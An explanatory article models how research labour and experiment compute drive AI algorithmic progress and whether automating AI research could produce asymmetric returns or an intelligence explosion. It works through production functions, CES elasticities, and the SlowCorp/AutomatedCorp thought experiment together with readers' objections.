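# Models of what drives AI research progress, and how varying research labour can test them

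## What does it mean for returns to research labour to be asymmetric?

Artificial intelligence improves for two broad reasons. Developers train systems with more computing power and data, and researchers find better methods that yield a more capable system from the same computing power. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the word "software" for these methods, which include the structure of a model, the algorithm that trains it, the techniques for obtaining good data, and the tools and instructions that developers wrap around a finished model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods that lowers the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and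 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026).

The two most important inputs to this kind of progress are research labour, the thinking and engineering work that goes into AI research, and experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. Some people think the returns to research labour are asymmetric, meaning that having far fewer or much slower researchers would slow progress drastically, but having far more or much faster ones would speed it up only a little.

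Asymmetry matters because AI systems may soon supply enormous amounts of research labour, while the supply of chips grows much more slowly. Even complete automation of AI research might speed it up only modestly if returns are strongly asymmetric, but could otherwise fit years of progress into months. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed at anything from 2 to 20 times the present pace, and stressed how unsure they were.

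### The research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that presenting training data in a different order would let a language model learn as much from less computation. To test this, she decides how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and which measurement would show whether she is right. Then someone writes the code, and a cluster of chips runs it for hours or weeks. She has to judge whether any gain is real or an accident of the set-up. If it looks real, her team repeats the test on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The company uses the change to train a model for release only after these tests. The team uses the results, good or bad, to decide what to try next.

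Real research has many more parts than this. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, lists over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's reference entry on the list gives these categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Even "run" includes work for people. According to Epoch AI, they have to monitor training runs and fix problems, keep large clusters of chips working, and keep the systems that serve the public stable.

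*When AI Builds Itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, divides the work more coarsely, into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, and deciding which ideas to try next). Coding and debugging stood out in the interviews for Owen's (2024) *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* as the tasks that AI could speed up most. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that it was delegating a growing share of its AI development to AI systems.

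Labour is used at every stage of the cycle, while experiment compute is used when the code runs, especially when a team repeats a test at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of released models. They also list a third input, the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers. This is a way of obtaining labour, and its cost replaces a salary.

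Labour can also change how much a company learns from a given amount of experiment compute. A careful researcher catches a bug before the run starts, or stops a failing run early. She may also learn from a small experiment what a large one would have shown. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. It is unclear how much compute such methods could save, and some of the researchers in Forethought's interviews expected little from better design and monitoring of experiments.

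### Number, speed and quality

"More labour" can mean more workers, faster workers or better workers. This distinction is central to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, in which Greenblatt and Lifland compare imagined companies whose workforces differ in all three respects.

Extra workers help when tasks can be done in parallel. Two teams can test two ideas in the same week, but they may also duplicate each other's work or spend time keeping each other informed. The resulting loss in output per worker is called the parallelisation penalty.

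Making researchers faster speeds up work that has to happen in order. A researcher must read one result before she can design the experiment that builds on it, and hiring a colleague does little to shorten that sequence. If she thought and typed ten times as fast, her part of each round would take a tenth of the time, although the experiments would take as long as before to run on the chips.

Quality includes research taste, which is skill in choosing problems and experiments and interpreting results. A researcher with better taste may need one experiment where a colleague needs five. Greenblatt and Lifland think the best researchers' quality matters more than the median researcher's, so average quality can be a misleading measure.

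A company that wants more labour today mostly changes the number of workers. It can hire, but as Greenblatt and Lifland observe, it effectively cannot pay for employees who are much faster or much better than those on the market. AI labour could change number, speed and quality all at once. A formula with a single symbol L for labour does not distinguish these changes, yet ten times as many workers need not have the same effect as workers ten times as fast, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

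### Production functions and elasticities

A production function is a formula that gives the rate of research progress for each combination of inputs. With P for the rate of progress, L for research labour and E for experiment compute, it has the form

P = f(L, E).

To isolate the effect of labour, one keeps E and everything else fixed and writes simply f(L).

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more labour brings half a per cent more progress, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour is 0.5. In symbols,

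ε = (∂P/∂L) × (L/P) = ∂ log P / ∂ log L.

The second expression means that the elasticity is the slope of the curve on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

For a power law, f(L) = c × L^a, that graph is a straight line, and the elasticity equals the exponent a at every level of labour. For most other functions, the elasticity changes with the amount of labour. Nobody knows which kind of function describes AI research. Cunningham and colleagues say its shape is not obvious, since it depends on how AI systems differ from people and on how much extra intelligence is worth. They need only the elasticity at a given moment, because they want to tell whether AI progress is self-reinforcing at that moment. Predicting the effect of ten or a hundred times as much labour requires knowing the whole curve.

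### The definition of asymmetry

Let L now stand for the present amount of labour and k for some factor greater than one. With the other inputs fixed, the gain from multiplying labour by k is

G(k) = f(kL) / f(L),

and the loss from dividing it by k is

D(k) = f(L) / f(L/k).

G(10) = 3 means that ten times the labour makes progress three times as fast, and D(10) = 3 means that a tenth of the labour makes progress a third as fast. Returns are symmetric for a given k when G(k) = D(k). The view described at the start is that D is much larger than G.

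A power law is symmetric for every k, because G(k) = (kL)^a / L^a = k^a and D(k) is also k^a. With a = 0.5, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the progress, and a tenth of the labour divides progress by the same factor. A power law is also the only continuous curve that is symmetric for every k from every starting level of labour, so symmetry at all levels of labour implies a constant elasticity.

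The next table compares this power law with two other invented curves. In all three, the present amount of labour and the present rate of progress equal 1.

| Curve | A tenth of the labour | Half | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, L^0.5 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Flattening curve, 2L/(1 + L) | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| Steepening curve, (1 + L)/2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

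The flattening curve never rises above 2, however many researchers join. Ten times the labour speeds progress up by a factor of 1.8, while a tenth of the labour slows it down by a factor of 5.5, so D(10) is about three times G(10). The gap is much smaller for a factor of two, where doubling labour speeds progress up by a factor of 1.33 and halving it slows progress down by a factor of 1.5. Because the size of the asymmetry depends on k, a claim of asymmetry is incomplete without a value of k.

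The curve labelled "steepening" is a straight line on ordinary axes and steepens only on logarithmic ones. It describes a field in which half of present progress would happen without any research labour and the rest is proportional to labour. Its asymmetry is in the opposite direction, since multiplying labour by 10 speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5 (G(10) = 5.5), while dividing labour by 10 slows it by a factor of 1.8 (D(10) = 1.8).

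The difference comes from how elasticity varies with the amount of labour. All three curves have an elasticity of 0.5 at the present amount, so one per cent more labour would have nearly the same effect on each. The flattening curve's elasticity is about 0.9 at a tenth of the present labour and about 0.09 at ten times as much. In general, D exceeds G when elasticity, averaged over the logarithm of labour, is higher below the starting point than above it.

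Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate the flattening case with a wheat field. With a hundredth of its usual water, the field yields far less, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps, because the land is the same size. They raise the example as a possible objection to their own view, but doubt that AI research resembles it very closely.

### Diminishing returns are something else

Asymmetry is different from diminishing returns, in which each additional worker adds less than the one before. The power law with a = 0.5 is symmetric, but it has diminishing returns. If a hundred researchers produce one unit of progress a month, a second hundred adds 0.41 units and a third hundred adds 0.32.

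A small gain from extra labour does not prove asymmetry either. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the labour would speed progress up by a factor of only 1.26, but a tenth of the labour would also slow it down by a factor of only 1.26. Someone can therefore think labour hardly matters in either direction without thinking returns are asymmetric. The asymmetric view is that losing labour would slow progress a lot and adding it would speed progress up only a little.

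Percentages also make changes by the same factor look unequal. Under the power law with a = 0.5, ten times the labour raises progress by 216 per cent and a tenth of the labour lowers it by 68 per cent, although both are changes by a factor of 3.2. Comparing ratios avoids this problem.

Asymmetry must eventually appear if progress at fixed compute has a ceiling and would stop altogether without labour. In that case G(k) is bounded while D(k) grows without limit, so D overtakes G once k is large enough. Some ceiling of this kind seems likely, and the disagreement is about how far away the flattening is. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that returns might flatten in an extreme limit, for instance once researchers had done all the useful theoretical work and always chose the best available experiment, but they see no particular reason to think that present research is near that limit.

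### The first effect and the later one

So far f(L) has described progress at one moment, with a given stock of knowledge. Over time researchers use up the easier ideas, which slows them down whatever the size of the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula from the economist Charles Jones. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, then

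dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ is the elasticity of present progress with respect to labour, the same as a above. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive, this rate falls as A rises.

If λ and β are both 0.5, and one company suddenly gets and keeps ten times the labour of an otherwise identical rival, its growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 3.2. From then on, it reaches any given level of efficiency in about a third of the time its rival needs. But it also exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so its growth rate falls faster. After many years, the two companies grow at almost the same percentage rate, and the first company's efficiency approaches ten times its rival's. How much the extra labour speeds up progress therefore depends on when the speedup is measured.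 G and D, as defined here, refer to the initial jump in growth rate.

When AI systems do the research, better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers. Forethought illustrates this with a simple model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency requires two papers, so it takes two months, and the chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires only one and a half times as many, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and later ones are quicker still.

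Forethought summarises this race as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought's best guess was roughly 1 to 4, which it lowered to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware. The lower range includes values on both sides of 1, so progress could either accelerate or fade.

The simple model also makes an assumption about the shape of f(L), that two AI researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. If the second researcher raised output by only half, the three papers needed for the second doubling in the faster case would take two months instead of one and a half. The first doubling also took two months, so progress would no longer accelerate at that step.

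## What does the thought experiment of slow and fast AI companies argue?

In a May 2025 essay on slow and fast AI companies, Greenblatt and Lifland explored how much AI research would speed up once AI systems did all of it. To do this, they asked how much progress would slow if a company had far less labour. They argue that anyone who thinks a much slower workforce would cripple an AI company needs a reason to think a much faster one would not transform it.

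### The three companies

The essay compares three imagined companies with the same total computing power. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-year is one H100 running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
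| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

The working times represent how fast each company's employees work. One can picture all three companies using the same 10 million chips over the same calendar year. SlowCorp's employees think and type 50 times more slowly than NormalCorp's, so each gets through about a week's work in that year. AutomatedCorp's employees are 50 times faster than NormalCorp's, and each gets through 50 years' work.

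NormalCorp represents a leading AI company in the near future. It has a core of about 300 experienced people and perhaps a fifth of the world's thousand best AI researchers, but most of its staff are typical technology workers hired over a few years.

AutomatedCorp's employees are AI systems. Greenblatt and Lifland took the number and speed of these systems from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and an independent estimate gave similar figures. The speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. Running one AI researcher at this speed takes about ten H100s, so a fifth of a stock of 10 million chips can run 200,000 AI researchers.

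These figures describe a company some time after it first automates its research, since the first AI researchers might be fewer and slower. The thought experiment also assumes that the AI researchers do not all think alike. Otherwise a large group of them could miss ideas that a group of people would find, even if each AI were as good as the best human researcher.

### From a slowdown to a speed-up

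Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which makes SlowCorp at least ten times slower. The move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies speed by 50 again and adds proportionally more workers. They conclude that this move should speed up algorithmic progress by at least roughly 10 times, with a best guess of around 20.

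In the notation used earlier, they estimate D for the lower jump and infer that G for the upper jump is at least as large. They present the factor of 10 as an intuition, but they defend the link between the two numbers. Given that link, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from AutomatedCorp. The argument is a problem only for someone who accepts a large slowdown but denies a large speed-up.

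If AutomatedCorp were more than 20 times faster, Greenblatt and Lifland find it hard to see how it could fail to make three years of overall AI progress in one. They assume that it reaches this level before 2032 and that nothing outside the company holds it back. They accept that a large initial speed-up could still fade quickly if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, but they think most of the disagreement is probably about the size of the initial speed-up.

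### Where the two jumps might differ

The essay includes a list of reasons why the upward jump might be worth less than the downward one. The most familiar is the parallelisation penalty. A common formula counts N workers as N^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and a lower α means a harsher penalty. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for a penalty that worsens as a company grows by making NormalCorp only 5 times the size of SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp 50 times the size of NormalCorp. If α is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, the two are worth almost the same:

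5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

This is a generous concession. With α at 0.7 throughout, the second increase would be worth a factor of about 15.

One commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's essay still thought the penalty might be worse, because a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and the work of managing them would grow faster than their number. For this reason, the commenter found a speed-up of 10 more likely than 20. Someone replied that with α at 0.4, about the harshest value they knew of, 50 times as many workers would still count as about 5 times as many, and these workers would also be 50 times faster.

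A rough calculation shows that speed accounts for most of the difference between the companies. It combines speed and effective numbers into a single quantity of labour and ignores quality. On this measure, NormalCorp has about 155 times as much labour as SlowCorp (50 × 3.1), and a power law with an exponent of about 0.46 turns that gap into a tenfold slowdown for SlowCorp. With the same exponent, AutomatedCorp's speed alone would make progress about 6 times faster, even if its 196,000 additional workers contributed nothing. However, the calculation assumes a constant elasticity, which someone who believes in asymmetry denies.

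Start-up costs may also create an asymmetry. People need time to get into a problem and to switch between tasks, so a year of work may achieve more than 50 times as much as a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest ignoring these costs, or giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. They note that 50 years might be worth more than 50 times one year for similar reasons, but they expect cutting a year to a week to do more damage, given how people work. This concession matters, but it applies more to how the essay describes slowness than to slowness itself, because an engineer who thinks slowly all year doesn't have to relearn her job every week.

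The changes in researcher quality are harder to compare. SlowCorp lacks everyone above the median, so its best researchers are worse than NormalCorp's, although its median researcher is just as good. AutomatedCorp's median researcher is far better than NormalCorp's, but its best are about the same. If a few excellent people account for most progress, the change in quality has a larger effect on progress at SlowCorp than at AutomatedCorp.

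Greenblatt and Lifland describe a version without this problem, in which every SlowCorp researcher is worse by the gap between the median and the best few, and every AutomatedCorp researcher is better by the same gap. They decided against it partly because readers would have to imagine superhuman researchers. They also expect early automation to bring many AI researchers near the level of the best humans, and to produce a few far better ones only later, or less probably. If they are right, the mismatch would exist in reality as well as in the essay. Automation would bring the less valuable kind of quality gain, and speed and numbers would have to supply most of the acceleration.

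Another reason is economic. A company that spends its money well gets the same progress from its last dollar on staff as from its last dollar on compute. SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are both far from this balance. As with water in the wheat field from the previous section, losing most of one input might therefore slow progress far more than a large surplus of it would speed progress up.

Asymmetric returns require both a balanced budget and inputs that are poor substitutes for each other, as land and water are assumed to be here. If wheat output followed a power law in each input, even a farmer with a perfectly balanced budget would have symmetric returns. The wheat example therefore illustrates asymmetry but does not show whether AI research has it.

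Greenblatt and Lifland give two reasons for doubting that balance matters much here. First, the compute used in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the image-recognition network AlexNet and 2025, so the field has not stayed within a narrow range where the inputs happen to match. Second, companies can only balance inputs they can buy, and they cannot hire much faster people.

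The strength of this second reply depends on why companies stop hiring. If they stop because additional people get in each other's way, faster people could still help enormously. But if they stop because they have too few chips to test more ideas, faster people would run short of chips too, and it wouldn't matter that companies were never able to buy speed.

### The view from inside SlowCorp

Someone might claim to know enough about how AI research works to say that the flattening begins here. For example, she might think today's researchers already get nearly everything they can out of their chips, so faster researchers would have little left to improve. This would be a mechanistic model, an account of the steps by which inputs become progress, detailed enough to predict the effect of changing an input.

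Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone could be very confident in such a model without experiments that vary labour. They also ask what someone who holds it would have believed at SlowCorp. People could easily have turned out slower or worse at AI research, relative to the compute they had, so there was no reason in advance to expect a world like NormalCorp's rather than one like SlowCorp's. Anyone who thinks labour is near saturation at NormalCorp must therefore expect that SlowCorp's staff would have made different observations and understood their work differently.

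A mechanistic model might be able to meet this demand. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp has one. With so many chips per person, SlowCorp's clusters might often stand idle while people decide what to run. If so, its staff would know that labour was scarce.

But a company short of labour would try to avoid idle chips. It could run each experiment at a larger scale, or let a program try thousands of settings with little thought about which were promising. SlowCorp's chips would then be as busy as NormalCorp's, and its researchers would also spend their days waiting for results. Busy chips and waiting researchers are therefore poor evidence that more labour would be wasted. Better evidence would have to differ between the two companies even after each had adapted its work to the labour and chips it had.

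### The slow aliens

To show why the limit to what labour can do with fixed compute need not be close, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a species of slow aliens. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. The aliens think 50 times more slowly than people. Their researchers are only as good as the median researcher at a human AI company, and they have about as much computing power.
2. If they imagine a company like AutomatedCorp, the improvement over their present workforce is much like the human step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.
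3. That step speeds up progress by about 10 times or more.
4. People do not know whether they are in a position like the aliens' or at a point where extra labour has just stopped helping.
5. They should therefore make about the same guess for the speed-up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as for the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

The first three steps are effective against some common arguments. If an alien economist said that every field eventually runs into bottlenecks, so faster researchers would achieve little, she would be wrong by a factor of ten. A human economist would have no better grounds for the same claim. Greenblatt and Lifland say that reasoning from reference classes applies just as well to the aliens. Only an analysis of the actual amount of labour, or of how it relates to the amount of compute, could show that humans are in a different position from the aliens. Greenblatt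 and Lifland do not know how to do such an analysis reliably, except by experiment.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. Beings 50 times faster than people could repeat the argument, and so could beings 50 times faster again, each expecting another tenfold gain. If there is a ceiling, one of these groups is wrong. Not knowing which group we belong to justifies a symmetrical guess only if there are many groups.

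A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose progress follows a power law in labour up to some level, the bend, and then stops rising. Call an increase in labour a "jump" if it would make progress ten times faster below the bend. The tenfold slowdown at SlowCorp then means that present labour is at or below the bend. If the bend is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to ten jumps above the present, on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next jump brings the full tenfold gain. If it is equally likely to be anywhere within two jumps, the chance is 50 per cent, and the average speed-up (the geometric mean) is about 5.6.

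So not knowing one's position supports something close to symmetry when the range of possible ceilings is wide, and less than symmetry when it is narrow. The model only allows curves to flatten, and including curves that steepen would raise the estimate again.

A field's position on its curve may also not be a matter of chance. Slow aliens with plenty of chips would probably hire many more researchers or spend less on chips, moving towards the point where hiring stops being worthwhile, as human companies do. If that point is set by a shortage of compute, both species would end up near the bend in their own curve, and the fact that neither chose its position deliberately would be no reason to expect symmetry. The natural reply is Greenblatt and Lifland's observation that companies cannot buy speed, but it has the limitation described above.

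### Adaptation and other objections from readers

The most substantial objection in the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's essay concerns the starting estimate of a tenfold slowdown. The commenter asked what anyone at SlowCorp would do with 625,000 H100s, since current research methods suit companies with the current ratio of labour to compute. The field adapted its methods as compute grew enormously over many years, but a company that suddenly had SlowCorp's workforce would, in the commenter's view, mostly flounder.

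The commenter imagined that in a field that had always been short of labour, the largest training runs would use far more chips in parallel and finish in a day. Companies would have invested heavily in automating the search for good settings and the analysis of how results change with scale. They might also have started a year or two earlier on models that use more computation when answering a question, and such models would now be more mature.

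SlowCorp is therefore slow both because it has too little labour and because its methods do not suit so small a workforce. Only the labour shortage is evidence about how much AutomatedCorp would speed up. AutomatedCorp has abundant labour, but its methods would also suit its workforce badly at first, though the commenter thought it would have enough labour to fix them. If the unsuitable methods accounted for a factor of 2 in a tenfold slowdown, for example, the shortage would account for a factor of 5, and the argument would support a fivefold speed-up rather than a tenfold one.

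The proper comparison would be with a SlowCorp that had developed under its own constraints. The commenter still expected that company to be slower than a normal one, but had no idea how much slower, so the exercise gave them no usable intuition. No one in the thread answered this strong objection. It removes much of the support for any particular number, though it gives no reason to think returns are asymmetric. It also means that studying an abrupt loss of researchers would overstate the effect of a lasting shortage.

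The commenter also noted that SlowCorp could not complete even an ordinary large training run, because such runs take longer than a week. This part of the comment is easier to answer, since Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to set such problems aside. Read literally, their table would let AutomatedCorp train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. In the calendar year that the table is meant to represent, this would be a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which would be possible only if the work could be spread over that many chips at once.

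Another reader could not ignore these hardware effects. Ten times as many chips do not generally finish a training run ten times sooner, because moving data between them takes time. The reader proposed giving every company 200,000 chips for 50 years and varying only how much people worked. SlowCorp's 800 employees would work one four-hour session a year, and NormalCorp's would work ordinary weeks for one month a year. This SlowCorp seemed likely to achieve much more than the original, though still much less than AutomatedCorp.

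The reply was to imagine chips that run 50 times faster at SlowCorp and 50 times slower at AutomatedCorp. The reader answered that SlowCorp would then also need faster networks, deliveries and downloads of data from websites. The reader eventually agreed that one should disregard all of this, but couldn't do so. The exchange doesn't undermine the essay's logic, but it suggests that some people who feel sure SlowCorp would be hopeless are reacting to the hardware and so overestimate the slowdown.

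One commenter doubted that AI systems would explore well enough, and thought that progress might depend on questioning how a problem is framed. If so, speeding up everything else would help little. A respondent replied that this amounts to rejecting the premise, since AutomatedCorp's researchers are by assumption as good as the best people. The respondent conceded that the first AI systems to fully automate research might be less flexible than people and worse at noticing patterns, and might make up for it with speed and knowledge.

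Another reader preferred to picture an AI workforce as more people with more time to think between experiments. On this picture, the speed-up depends on how much extra thinking time improves an experiment, and the reader tentatively judged these returns to be "quite harsh". Pooling the judgement of many researchers would also be difficult, because people acquire research taste mostly by running experiments, and more time to think does not mean more experiments.

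This picture fits the research cycle better than a comparison of weeks and years, and nobody replied to it. But low returns to thinking are not enough to produce asymmetry. If a week of thought improves an experiment only slightly more than a day, and a day only slightly more than ten minutes, then SlowCorp's experiments would be nearly as good as NormalCorp's, and the slowdown would be small too. For the returns to be asymmetric, thinking has to help a great deal up to about the amount of time researchers have now, and very little beyond that.

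## How could a shortage of compute limit what extra labour achieves?

Extra labour might stop helping because ideas have to be tested, and a company's chips can run only so many experiments in a month. A larger or faster workforce thinks of more changes to a training method, but once the researchers have more promising ideas than they can try, further ideas have to wait. If the same company lost most of its researchers, it would run short of ideas worth testing, and progress would slow a great deal. A shortage of experiment compute could therefore make returns to labour asymmetric, so that adding labour speeds up progress less than removing it slows progress down. Whether it does depends on how easily labour can replace compute and on how scarce each is today.

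### The CES production function

Economists often describe how inputs replace each other with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI companies. With L for research labour and K for experiment compute (E will soon have another meaning), the formula is

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

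F is effective research effort, and progress is faster when F is larger. Whitfill and Wu raise F to a power of at most 1 to allow for a parallelisation penalty. The examples below omit this penalty and hold the stock of knowledge fixed, so doubling F doubles the rate of progress.

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. When K and L both equal 1, γ is the elasticity of progress with respect to compute and 1 − γ is the elasticity with respect to labour, so with equal weights both elasticities are 0.5.

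The exponent ρ controls how easily one input replaces the other. Its effect is easiest to see at ρ = −1, where the formula becomes

F = 1 / (γ/K + (1−γ)/L).

One can read this as a research project that alternates between computing, which takes time γ/K, and thinking, which takes time (1−γ)/L. With equal weights, thinking initially takes half the total time, and ten times the labour cuts it to a twentieth of that original total. Computing takes as long as before, so the project finishes less than twice as fast. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, ensures that doubling both inputs always doubles F.

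Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to ρ by ρ = (σ−1)/σ. If chips become one per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of chips to researchers by σ per cent. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra labour can't push F above a ceiling set by the amount of compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the power law K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and research could continue with either one alone.

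The next table starts from K = L = 1 with equal weights and changes only labour.

| σ | ρ | Ten times the labour | A tenth of the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 times faster | 5.5 times slower |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 times faster | 3.2 times slower |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 times faster | 2.3 times slower |

When σ is 0.5, this is again the flattening curve 2L/(1 + L). When σ is 2, the asymmetry reverses. Compute makes up for much of the lost labour, while abundant labour takes over work that compute used to do, so labour's elasticity rises from 0.5 to about 0.76.

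### The present position on the curve

The size of the asymmetry depends on labour's weight as well as on σ. If σ stays at 0.5 but labour has a weight of 0.9, ten times the labour speeds progress by a factor of 5.3, and a tenth of the labour slows it by a factor of 9.1. Two people can therefore agree about how well labour replaces compute and still disagree about whether more labour would help much, because they give labour different weights.

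The labour weight describes a field's present situation more than the nature of research. A field with a labour weight of 0.9 behaves exactly like an equal-weight field with a ninth as much labour. Changing the weight therefore only moves the starting point along a single curve, as in this table for σ = 0.5 and K = 1.

| Labour at the start | Speed-up from ten times the labour | Slowdown from a tenth of the labour |
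|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Cutting our labour to a tenth would slow us down by a factor of 5.5, and people who already have a tenth of our labour would speed up by the same factor if they reached our level, because both changes cover the same stretch of the curve. The asymmetry between adding and removing labour is largest where labour and compute are about equally scarce. With much less labour, a change in either direction has a large effect, and with much more labour, it has a small effect.

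Strong asymmetry therefore requires a σ well below 1 and compute that is already about as scarce as labour. This matters for the argument by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, that automated research could bring large speed-ups. They reason from the reverse case, judging that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. In the balanced case with σ = 0.5, they would be right about the slowdown, but the speed-up would be less than twofold.

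The ceiling also affects whether progress can keep accelerating once AI systems do the research. Whitfill and Wu show that, if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced the same runaway growth.

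A σ of exactly 1 removes the ceiling, but labour can still have low returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the elasticity for compute at about two-thirds, based on how companies divide their spending. That leaves a third for labour, so ten times the labour would make progress only 2.2 times faster. If only labour grows, r, which determines whether progress accelerates, is also a third of what it would be if compute grew too. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r then fall below 1, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

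### Near-frontier experiments

AI companies have increased their computing power enormously. If raw compute were the input that mattered, any shortage should have been easing. But a test on a tiny model may reveal little about how to train one that takes a million times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore consider a second model, in which research needs labour and near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments is

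E = x × K_res / K_train.

K_res is the compute available for research, K_train is the compute that trains the company's frontier models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. E replaces K in the CES formula.

Suppose a company has 300 units of compute for experiments and its largest model takes 100 units to train. With x = 1, it can run three experiments at full scale. Some years later it has a hundred times as many chips, but its largest model also takes a hundred times as much compute, so it can still run only three. If training runs grow faster than the stock of chips, E falls. Growing compute may therefore never have eased the limit on experiments.

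A rough calculation shows how scarce near-frontier experiments could be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. If a near-frontier experiment is one that uses a hundredth as much compute as those final runs, OpenAI could have run about 900 that year, which would be less than one per researcher at a company with a thousand researchers.

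The value of x can change this greatly. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a company that can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the size has x = 1,000, so the company with three full-scale experiments effectively has 3,000. But a constant x multiplies E by the same number every year, so x has to rise to stop E from falling as models grow.

Labour might raise x. Better researchers could learn more from each small run, and extra researchers could work out why a method helps. Suppose x grows with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour roughly triples x. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, ten times the labour would then speed progress up by a factor of 4.8, and a tenth of the labour would slow it down by a factor of 6.6, compared with 1.8 and 5.5 when x is fixed. Most of the asymmetry disappears, even though near-frontier experiments and labour are as hard to substitute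 for each other as before. The ceiling also disappears, as long as x keeps rising.

### The case against a low ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that complementarity would soon stop a speed-up driven by software alone. They had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson examines this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concludes that compute probably won't be a hard limit until late in such a speed-up.

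Davidson calculates, for different values of ρ, the greatest speed-up that unlimited labour could bring. The last column of the next table follows his calculation, with equal weights and fixed compute. The columns before it apply the same formula to smaller increases in labour.

| ρ | σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
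| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The manufacturing estimate implies that even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would make AI progress only about six times faster. Davidson understands economic estimates of ρ to range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at about 2 to 100 times. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

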